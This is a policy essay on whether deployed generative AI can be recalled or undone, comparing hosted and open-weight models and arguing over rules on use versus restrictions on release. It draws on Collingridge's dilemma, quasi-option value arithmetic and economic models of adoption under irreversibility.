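# The "toothpaste out of the tube" argument: can generative AI be reversed once deployed, and what follows for regulation?

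## What the argument claims, and what there would be to undo

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from many existing examples. When lawmakers discuss rules for it, someone usually objects that the toothpaste is out of the tube, meaning that people already have the technology and nobody can take it back. Word Histories' *‘to put the toothpaste back in the tube’* (2022) traces the American phrase to a story that a Kentucky newspaper printed in August 1925. Writers on AI also speak of a genie that will not go back into its bottle. In the Russian version, nobody can turn minced meat back through the grinder. Российская газета used it as the title of *Фарш невозможно провернуть назад* (2026), an article on why attempts to limit AI fail.

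The slogan combines a claim about what people can undo with a claim about what the law should do. The first depends on engineering, cost and enforcement. The second also depends on values and on a rule's purpose, so a person can accept either claim and reject the other.

### The argument in steps

An unusually complete version comes from the marketing analyst Christopher Penn, in *You Ask, I Answer* (2023). A listener had asked how society could keep generative AI under control. Penn answered that it was too late to switch the technology off, and too late to regulate it through a central company such as OpenAI, because anyone could download good models and alter them on a gaming laptop. The law should therefore punish misuse, with an extra penalty for criminals who use AI. With nothing left implicit, the reasoning goes like this:

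1. Companies have deployed generative AI.
2. Nobody can take back what they have deployed.
3. A rule on a technology is worth making only if someone can take the technology back, or control who has it.
4. So rules on the technology itself are pointless, and the law should govern only what people do with it.

The weakest of the three premises, which Penn never quite states, is that a rule needs this kind of control. Penn compares AI models to chainsaws, whose makers cannot stop a buyer from attacking somebody. But a safety standard can still bind the maker of the next chainsaw, even though no one will collect the ones already sold. A rule can also be worth having when some people evade it. Hospitals, banks and schools mostly obey the law, so a rule that applies to them covers much of the use that matters.

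The same starting point leads to the opposite conclusion when it is combined with a different premise. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, agree with Penn that downloadable models come with "no undo button". But they add that people should not take an irreversible step until they have good evidence that it is safe, and conclude that developers should publish powerful models only after showing that they can manage the risks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, similarly argue that models should have to pass stricter tests before publication because publication is "one-directional". Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models itself, so at least one party conceding the point has something to lose by it.

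*The Toothpaste is Out. We Don't Have to Use It*, a blog post by anti.voyager.studio, adds another premise, that the existence of a technology does not oblige anyone to use it. The post grants that nobody can un-invent the models, but it points out that societies restrict nuclear weapons and dangerous drugs even though they cannot forget how to make them, and it calls for strong regulation. Its author is an AI persona that a developer built to argue against AI, so the post is not evidence of what people believe, but this step in the reasoning is sound.

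Some arguments that end near Penn's conclusion hardly depend on irreversibility. Ian Oppermann, then chief data scientist of the Australian state of New South Wales, wrote in The Policymaker's *The AI genie is out of the bottle* (2023) that regulation should stay with principles and outcomes, mainly because technology changes so much faster than law that a rule naming a particular technology soon goes out of date. That would be true even if every model could be recalled. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium on AI development in September 2026 because, as NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported, the United States would "lose our edge to China". His reason is based on what a rival will do, and it applies equally to a system that its owner could easily switch off.

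This leaves open whether anyone can take back what companies have deployed. That depends on what they deployed, so it helps to know how a model is made and where it runs.

### How a model is made and where it runs

A model of this kind is a network of simple calculating units, arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one affects the other. At the start of training the weights are more or less random, and so is the output. The training software gives a text model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds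 of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has this file and computers large enough to run it has the model. No part of the file corresponds to a particular book, because each training example changes a great many weights by a tiny amount, and each weight is shaped by a great many examples. The model can nevertheless reproduce some training texts nearly word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, warn lawyers against reading intent into the word. Training treats the examples that a model memorises no differently from the others, so a developer cannot simply look up in the training records which texts the model has memorised.

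Changing a trained model takes little compute compared with training one from scratch. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, for instance to turn a general chatbot into a tutor. It starts from the old weights and keeps most of what they encode. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without transferring its weights.

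For the toothpaste argument, the important difference is where the model's weights are stored. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users never hold the weights, so the provider can alter the model, refuse a customer or shut it down entirely. At least one widely deployed generative AI model has been withdrawn and later restored. The legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. Because the company could not sort users by nationality, it withdrew the models from everyone in June 2026. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the return of global access on 1 July.

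With an open-weight model, the developer posts the file itself on a public site, where anyone can download, keep and alter it. Many people call such models open source, but most releases leave out the training data and training code, so a downloader can run and change the model but not rebuild it from scratch. As Tse and colleagues put it, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Penn's argument is mainly about open-weight models. It has some bearing on hosted models too, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A government that shuts down a hosted service may soon find a similar model on download sites.

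### Six things one might want to undo

"Taking back generative AI" could mean undoing any of these:

- the published know-how, meaning the research papers and working experience that tell engineers how to build such models;
- the weights that a developer holds;
- the copies of those weights that other people hold;
- the influence of particular data on the weights;
- the outputs already in circulation, such as essays, images, program code and fake recordings;
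- the habits and institutions that people have built around the tools.

When people say that nobody can un-invent AI, they usually mean the know-how, and they are right. But know-how is further from a working system than the phrase suggests. Someone who has read every paper still needs the data, the chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, all of which a law can regulate. A copy of the finished weights, however, spares its owner nearly all of that expense.

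The developer's copy of a model's weights is identical to the copies other people hold, but different people can act on each. Withdrawal stops further supply, which a developer can always do for its own service or download page. Recall means taking back or disabling copies that others already have, which requires finding those copies first.

The influence of training data is present in every copy of a model, whoever holds it, including copies that other people have since fine-tuned. Deleting the original document from the developer's training collection does not change the model's weights. Removal takes the data's influence out of the weights, while suppression only stops certain outputs from appearing, for example with a filter that blocks a passage before the user sees it. Machine unlearning, a set of methods for making a trained model behave as if certain data had not been used, aims to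 achieve removal without a new training run.

Outputs and habits lie outside the model, so both would survive the deletion of every copy of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that whether an action is reversible is a judgement about the world, not the database, because a recalled e-mail "is still read". *The enrichment paradox* (2026) mathematically models what happens to human skills when people hand tasks to AI. In that model, a society that delegates a skill for ten years needs centuries of practice without AI to get it back. This result depends on an assumption, not an observation, that people regain a skill in proportion to how much of it they have left, so those with almost none regain almost nothing. Real beginners, however, can learn from books and from teachers elsewhere. It is more believable that recovering a skill takes longer than ceasing to use AI.

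### Reversal as a matter of degree

A yes-or-no answer on whether each of these is reversible leaves out most of what a lawmaker would want to know. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a finer scale, designed for AI agents (programs that act on files, accounts and messages) but also well suited to this question. The lowest of its five levels covers actions with no outside effect. Next come restorable actions, after which someone can put the earlier state back exactly, and then compensable actions, where a known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent with bounded effort. Above those are actions that are hard to recover from, because recovery needs outside help or unbounded effort. The highest level covers irreversible actions, whose consequences nobody can undo or make up for.

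Their conditions for exact restoration are strict. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person who wants to go back must be able to restore that state without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. Almost nothing a company has released to the public meets the last condition, so if "taking back" means exact restoration, the slogan is true of AI and of nearly everything else ever published. A newspaper cannot take back an article in that sense either. It can print a correction, and libel law relies on corrections and damages.

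It is more useful to measure a reversal by what it costs and who pays, how long it takes, and what remains afterwards. These vary independently. Switching off a hosted model is quick, but much remains afterwards. Training a new model without a certain book is slow and expensive. It keeps the book out of the new weights but doesn't change the old ones.

### A pirated novel in a school chatbot

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a huge collection of text that includes a pirated copy of a novel. It sells the chatbot as a hosted service and also publishes the weights. A supplier downloads them, fine-tunes the model on schoolbooks and installs it on a school's own server. The teachers replace their reading course with one they write around the chatbot. Two years later the novelist finds that the model can reproduce whole pages of the book, and wants all of this undone.

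The novelist's objection does not concern know-how, because the company's methods would have worked without the novel.

The company can end its hosted service the same day and delete its weights the next, losing its customers and whatever it spent on training. The school's chatbot keeps running because it does not run on the company's computers. Perez writes that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, and the same is true of copies of a model. The school's copy is fairly easy to deal with, since the supplier has a contract with the school and knows its address. Other people downloaded the file without leaving a name, so there may be no one to contact about their copies. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the school's copy is compensable if the supplier can offer a replacement at a known price. The anonymous copies are hard to recover at best, and some probably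 cannot be recovered.

If the company wants to stay in business, it can filter its service so that pages of the novel no longer appear. This is cheap, but it is suppression, because the weights don't change. The school's copy has no such filter. The company could instead train a new model without the novel, at great expense, and publish it. But Tse and colleagues point out that an improved version of an open-weight model helps only where people choose to install it, and a school whose chatbot already works has little reason to replace it quickly in the middle of the year.

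Meanwhile, the pupils have worksheets containing passages from the novel. The school can collect the worksheets in a morning, but it cannot undo the pupils' reading of them. The novelist may well be satisfied with a payment for that reading.

The reading course would change last, if at all. Going back to the old one would take the teachers a term or a year of rewriting, and would be harder if those who taught it have left. The school would more likely buy a different chatbot and carry on with the course. That would rid the school of the pirated book, as the novelist wanted, but a parent who had objected to chatbots in the classroom would still find one there.

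## The view that AI cannot be undone, so law should govern its use

People who say that AI cannot be undone usually still want laws to govern it. They want the law to punish anyone who uses a model to do harm, and to leave the model available to everyone else.

### Who has used the argument

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Cory Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars. He then told Marcus that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" and asked him how to set up an agency for AI. Marcus replied that "there are more genies yet to come, from more bottles". Booker also dismissed the six-month moratorium that some executives and researchers had requested that March, saying there was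 "no enforcement body to enforce a pause", CBS News reported.

Two weeks later, a short news article and a law firm's blog post took up the image in response to a one-sentence public warning that AI might cause human extinction. Chris Smith's *We can't put the ChatGPT AI genie back in the bottle* (2023), published by BGR, predicts that regulation is certain but will come too late. Katten's *The AI Genie Is Not Going Back in the Bottle* also ends by expecting legislation, on the grounds that neither scientists nor markets will restrain themselves. In August, Ian Oppermann ended his article in The Policymaker with the genie image.

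The American examples from 2025 concern competition with China more than whether AI can be undone. Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* reports that at a hearing in May, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that copying European rules would set the country back in the race. Altman had recommended licences for the most powerful systems in 2023, but at this hearing he called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet systems before release, according to a press summary quoted in the blogger thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. In August, the law firm Fisher Phillips reported the views of the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte in *Regulate AI Outcomes, Not AI Tools* (2025), whose title gave the policy of governing AI's use a slogan.

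Российская газета published its minced-meat headline in August 2026, but the experts it interviewed were less fatalistic.

### Why they prefer rules on use

Penn uses the example of a spreadsheet to explain why it is hard to stop misuse through the supplier. Microsoft might be able to switch off a criminal's copy of Excel, but the criminal would download a free program that does the same work. An open-weight model is likewise a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Evgeny Burnaev of Skoltech, a Russian technical university, told Российская газета that papers, software libraries and engineering techniques also spread too fast for one country to keep them for long.

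Competition gives people a reason to keep building. Smith writes that if OpenAI does not produce a better model than its current one, Google will, and that governments will continue because they fear their enemies. Katten asks scientists who might slow their own research, "who goes first?" A company that stops alone loses its customers, and the technology advances anyway. This is a good argument against voluntary restraint, but a weaker one against a law that binds every competitor in a country at once. Countries would still face the same question among themselves, however, and the Department of Justice (2026) invoked American leadership in AI even when addressing a court about copyright.

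Restrictions can also harm users. When education departments in Australia and elsewhere banned students from using generative AI, Oppermann expected the bans to fail because anyone not covered would have a real or imagined advantage, and students would use the tools elsewhere. He thought schools should change how they assess learning. Under the European Union's AI Act, Anthropic began to watermark text by slightly adjusting how a model chooses words so that software can later recognise its output. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector*, objects that the burden falls most heavily on people who use the technology properly.

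The extra penalty Penn proposes copies American hate-crime laws, which lengthen the sentence for an existing offence when the motive was, say, the victim's race. Someone who clones a voice to stage a fake ransom call is already guilty of fraud, and would serve longer. Oppermann's rules would apply before anyone commits a crime. They would require a human with real authority to make any decision that matters, and would allow the person affected to contest it and obtain a remedy. At the 2023 hearing, Montgomery similarly wanted to regulate AI "where it's touching people and society".

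### Resilience without inevitability

The most developed version of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions remained in charge. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology follows its own course whatever people decide, and describe AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". They think people can still choose how to control AI and that restricting access is usually a bad choice, so their conclusion does not depend on the claim that AI cannot be undone.

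They call that choice nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, and use it to cover export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, which they define, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software makers to use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

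A chatbot might explain how to make a pathogen for use as a weapon, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, they can stop an attacker who learned the method from a chatbot, a library or a former colleague, whereas restricting the chatbot affects only attackers who would have learned it there.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation are practical. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, a state can easily afford to train a leading model, and "malicious actors can simply ignore licensing requirements". Other objections would hold even if everyone obeyed and developers could recall every copy of a model. When many applications rely on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Windows. Only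 the few licensed companies could study the best models closely. And a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which Narayanan and Kapoor think include most estimates of catastrophic risk from AI.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, partly for claiming that advanced AI will spread slowly. If the group is right, much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs and the economy fails. Their case for resilience depends less on slow adoption, as they explained in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Attackers can use a new capability before offices reorganise their work around AI. The risk of misuse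 depends on whether that capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that no unaided human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders ended up relying on them, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years fifteen-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites, and that AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids exposed. Software companies can distribute a repair in days, so I would not put much weight on this precedent in other fields.

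A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that the 2025 argument does not apply to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. So a lawmaker could accept the whole argument and still act against a company whose product makes fake nude pictures.

### Restricting what nobody can un-invent

Burnaev, whose interview appeared under the minced-meat headline, considers it quite realistic to restrict access to leading models, though not to block it completely. He compares export control to a turnstile, which determines who gets through, when and at what price, but does not guarantee keeping everyone out. In AI, he argues, a delay of a year or two matters a great deal. The controls work best on things that are physically scarce, such as chips and data centres, but even these controls leak. Alexander Danilov, who runs the software company Nodul, told the same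 newspaper that American officials needed almost a year and a half to close a loophole for foreign subsidiaries buying chips.

Even if nobody can un-invent generative AI, it may still be possible to restrict it. The objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban applies equally to the penalties that Penn recommends. A fraudster abroad can ignore a law against fraud as easily as a licensing rule, and ten extra years in prison deter only someone who expects to be caught. Licensing at least applies to a small number of companies that regulators can find.

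Enforcing rules on use also takes some help from suppliers. Police investigating a cloned voice may have to ask the provider of a hosted model who made the recording, and only a developer can build a watermark into a model before it reaches users. If a fraudster runs an open-weight model on his own laptop, there is no provider to ask, and he may be able to switch the watermark off. Misuse is therefore hardest to trace in the models that are hardest to restrict, which is a serious problem for anyone who favors rules on use because supply can no longer be controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, since their list includes transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.

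At the 2023 hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only the harmful act, and Altman answered "both". He suggested licensing models above a certain amount of computing power or, preferably, above a certain level of ability, such as being able to help create new biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source projects would face lighter rules. Obernolte, who had wanted to regulate outcomes and not tools, has moved in a similar direction. In July 2026 he introduced a bill on the development and deployment of advanced AI, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). His office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* quotes a supporter of the wider legislative package who warned against regulating "ourselves into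 falling behind China", but the supporter was objecting to fifty different sets of state rules, which is compatible with one strict national rule.

Other politicians accept the race but still want limits on the product. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reports that the Colorado senator wants to compete with China while regulating the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, reports that by September 2026 Altman was again calling for more government oversight, after a series of hacks involving AI agents. Downloadable models were available throughout his changes of position, so irreversibility alone can hardly explain them.

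Penn's advice to enforce existing laws faces a different objection. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare stretching old laws over new technology to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline. Each shortcut makes the next change harder, until the team has to stop and rebuild. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rebuild the law and create an expert agency. Fraud law probably needs little rebuilding, because the victim of a voice-cloning scam has lost money in a familiar way. It is harder to find an old law specifying what a developer must test before release.

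### What partial control costs

Defenders of rules on use can accept that restricting access to AI is possible but argue that it isn't worthwhile, as Kapoor and Narayanan do in their 2026 essay. Nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think restrictions on access gain a few months at most. Chips are a partial exception, but a country with fewer chips can still download a finished model. To gain more time, a government would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit access to hosted ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

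The US order that caused all users to lose access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted eighteen days. That month, Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relayed a Politico report that executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now found his improvised crackdown worse than anything his predecessor had proposed. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. Both complaints are about arbitrary power, and a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of them.

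Two of the figures in Российская газета need more caution. Danis Gayazov of the AI platform GPTunneL says that American models' share on OpenRouter, a service offering hundreds of models, fell from about 70 to 30 per cent in a year, and he presents the fall as an effect of restrictions. An eighteen-day order near the end of that year cannot explain most of it. Danilov calculates that several safety filters, each 90 per cent accurate, would together let through only 59 per cent of legitimate requests. That figure is 0.9 to the fifth power, and it assumes that the filters make their mistakes independently. If they wrongly blocked the same requests, they would block fewer in total.

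The historical evidence for the fear of escalation is mixed, and some of it comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's own essay. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions. A 1995 bill against bomb-making instructions on the internet became much narrower before it passed. But Kapoor and Narayanan link the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite to a lasting increase in surveillance.

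The value of a few months' delay depends on what people do with the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that the US government has done little to build resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. A fair comparison would judge both restrictions and resilience by how governments actually carry them out. If hospitals have not repaired their systems by the time a dangerous model becomes freely available, neither the delay nor the advice to rely on resilience will have helped them.

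Their 2025 essay also concedes that one of their recommendations could backfire if they have misjudged the technology. Most of the measures would help in any case, but promoting open-weight models, which spreads power and aids defenders if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments can cancel a subsidy or repeal a reporting duty, but they cannot easily recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

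## The view that what cannot be undone must be decided before release

If nobody can recall a published model, the decision to publish it is the last decision about who will have it. Özcan, Tse and their colleagues therefore want strict conditions on publication. Whether their advice is good depends largely on what anyone can find out about a model before it is published.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

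The best-known source of this argument is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. He wrote that early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

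Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everybody knows about the harms, but change is very hard because so much else has been built around the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment. The teachers who rewrote their reading course around a chatbot created the same problem on a small scale.

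Collingridge thought that attempts to predict harms earlier would fail, although people often cite his dilemma as a reason to make them. He also thought that decision makers at this stage often cannot even put probabilities on what might happen. He advised them to prefer choices that are easy to correct, where they would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, suffer little from it in the meantime, and fix it at little expense. Genus and Stirling list some of the practical advice that follows from this: keep several technical options alive, favour low fixed costs, build many small units instead of a few huge ones, and keep scrutinising a technology once it is established.

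Collingridge's test is how soon the developer would learn of a mistake and what it could then change, which differs from asking the developer to prove that a model is safe. A hosted model does better on this test than the same model published as open weights, even though the two are equally likely to give a dangerous answer. But his advice also counts against hosting in some respects. A hosted service needs very large and expensive data centres, and a country whose schools all rent one company's model has few alternatives. These problems resemble the warning signs in his studies of nuclear power and the space shuttle.

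Croy objects that correctability costs money and that nobody can say how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution that no one expected. If people are as ignorant as Collingridge says, Croy argues, they have no reason to prefer one path to another, and can conclude at most that some of the technologies under development should be correctable. This is a fair criticism of a rule meant for every technology, but it has less force against a decision about publishing weights, because the developer already knows roughly what its customers would give up by using a hosted version, and researchers have already named several of the harms to look for. The developer still needs a way to weigh that loss against the benefit of correctability, and economists have had one since 1974.

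### What it is worth to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a decision maker should compare an irreversible development with leaving a place as it is. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, illustrates their argument with a redwood forest. An owner who preserves the forest can still have it cut down later, but cutting it down now cannot be undone. Preserving it therefore has extra value if the owner expects to learn something in the meantime. Claude Henry also published this idea in 1974. The OECD explains in its guide to cost-benefit analysis that this extra value exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more. Economists call it option value or, to distinguish it from a related idea, quasi-option value.

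A small example shows how much difference irreversibility can make. Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and there are two periods, now and later. With probability 0.7 the world is in a good state, in which the total benefit of release to everyone affected is 10 now and 40 later. With probability 0.3 it is in a bad state, in which release does harm of 15 now and 85 later. Nobody yet knows which state the world is in.

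| Choice | Result in the good state | Result in the bad state | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 10 + 40 = 50 | −15 − 85 = −100 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the state, then choose | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Release now, and withdraw after the first period if the state is bad | 10 + 40 = 50 | −15 | 30.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 40 | −85 | 2.5 |

Each expected value is 0.7 times the result in the good state plus 0.3 times the result in the bad state. Someone who overlooks the chance to learn the state will compare the first row (5) with the last (2.5) and release at once. Someone who expects to learn the state will wait, because waiting then has an expected value of 28, far more than 5.

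The gap between 28 and 2.5 is the quasi-option value, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) define it in *Quasi-Option Value*. It equals 25.5, which is what a 30 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 85 is worth. Being able to withdraw a model after release adds the same 25.5 to the value of releasing it, because it gives the same chance of avoiding that loss. Withdrawable release is therefore worth 2.5 more than waiting, which is the expected benefit of using the model in the first period.

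That narrow lead depends on the withdrawal being free and complete. If even a tenth of the later harm continued after it, waiting would be better. Similarly, the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have to prevent about nine-tenths of the later harm to make irreversible release as good as waiting. Even a poor test during the wait is just enough to make waiting better than irreversible release, if it never fails a good model and catches a bad one one time in ten.

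These thresholds depend on the numbers chosen for the example. If the chance of the bad state were below about 9 per cent, the developer should release at once, even if it could not reverse the release. Arrow and Fisher did not rule out irreversible steps, as Fisher and Hanemann stress by quoting them. Irreversibility makes a step less attractive by a certain amount, but the step may still be worth taking. In the example, learning the state before release would be worth at most 23.

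### A model in which society learns by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extended this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. The paper leaves the cause of this open, but its example is secondary schools that cannot give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. The schools in this example cannot undo a habit, so the model can apply to a hosted chatbot as well as to published weights.

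They imagine a planner who wants the highest expected output after subtracting any damage, and who has no special dislike of risk. The planner should let a sector switch when

extra output now > chance that a disaster is coming × rate at which it would arrive × chance of being stuck × lifetime loss from being stuck.

If every sector could always switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

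In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the chance of a disaster at 20 per cent, about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because their figure also includes lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average, that half of the sectors using the technology cannot then abandon it, and that the yearly damage is between one and five times what the sector produces with it. The planner learns as time passes. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce its estimated chance from 20 to about 8 per cent, and forty would reduce it to about 3.

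With these figures, the best plan is very slow. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8. The least risky sectors adopt first, and the pace quickens as confidence grows. The plan is slow partly because the paper assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it early gains little. Under the paper's condition, nobody should adopt it for about 18 years in the slower-growth case, or about 9 years in the faster one.

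Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a more promising technology should take longer to spread. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when growth is fast, a short delay gives up little compared with the later gains. The arithmetic is rather sensitive, however, to the growth rate and to the assumption that a sector stuck with the technology can never abandon it. The sector's losses grow by 3.8 per cent a year and the planner discounts them by 4 per cent, so its lifetime loss is 500 times the first year's. With growth of 2.6 per cent, it would be about 71 times. If schools could get rid of a harmful chatbot after ten years of effort, most of that difference would disappear. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that when damages are small compared with output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

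By the same formula, if only a tenth of sectors were unable to go back, instead of half, full adoption in the slower-growing case would take a little over 20 years. A rule that made it easier for schools and hospitals to leave a supplier would therefore let them start using AI sooner, so it is hard to call such a rule hostile to the technology.

Left to themselves, firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a use that harms the public, such as spreading disinformation on social media, can be profitable. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of the harms to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest a simpler rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. It lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes the most dangerous ones wait until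 a set date.

They advise caution about these results and list other assumptions that would change them. If a government could prevent misuse, for instance, faster adoption might be best. The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts or recommendations. The most questionable assumption is that society learns equally fast whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does.

### A model in which society learns by using

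Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied to an earlier version of their paper by changing this assumption. He calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning." In his own model, the planner learns by doing. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing if nobody uses AI.

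Suppose first that adoption is reversible, that using AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that the harm is 3 if AI turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. A planner who could never learn would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 33 per cent. A planner who learns by doing should adopt it fully at any chance below about 49 per cent. Between 33 and 49 per cent, this planner expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to find out whether AI is harmful, knowing that AI can be abandoned if it is.

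If adoption is irreversible, how much AI a planner should adopt depends on the planner's initial beliefs. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should keep it out of part of the economy to avoid being stuck with a mistake. A pessimist who would otherwise have refused AI altogether may have reason to try some of it. Learning in the lab never gives any planner a reason to adopt sooner, and it gives the optimist a reason to delay if adoption is irreversible.

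*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary published by Economic Policy, the journal that printed Gans's article, says that his result turns the precautionary argument "on its head" and leaves no reason to delay. That goes further than his own analysis, in which an optimist still slows down when the choice is irreversible. Also, when Gans writes that learning accelerates adoption, he means faster than a planner who cannot learn would choose, not faster than companies are moving now. Companies that bear only part of the harm could still be moving too fast.

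This disagreement is older than either model. In 1985 Fisher and Hanemann distinguished independent learning, which happens whether or not anyone develops a site, from dependent learning, which requires development. A company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can look for medicinal plants in a forest without clearing it. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental disputes, though they regarded this as an empirical question. They added that a great deal depends on how much development is needed to get the information.

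The release example supports this. Suppose that learning requires use, that nobody can reverse that use, and that benefits and harms are proportional to the number of users. If a trial with 5 per cent of users is enough to reveal the state, its expected value is about 26.9, nearly as high as that of waiting if the state could be learned without any release. If the chance of discovering a bad state only equals the share of people using the model, as Gans assumes, the best first step is to release it to about 55 per cent of users, and the expected value falls to about 10.2. That is still higher than the 5 from full release or the 2.5 from waiting without learning. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some of the standard results change when the choice is one of degree.

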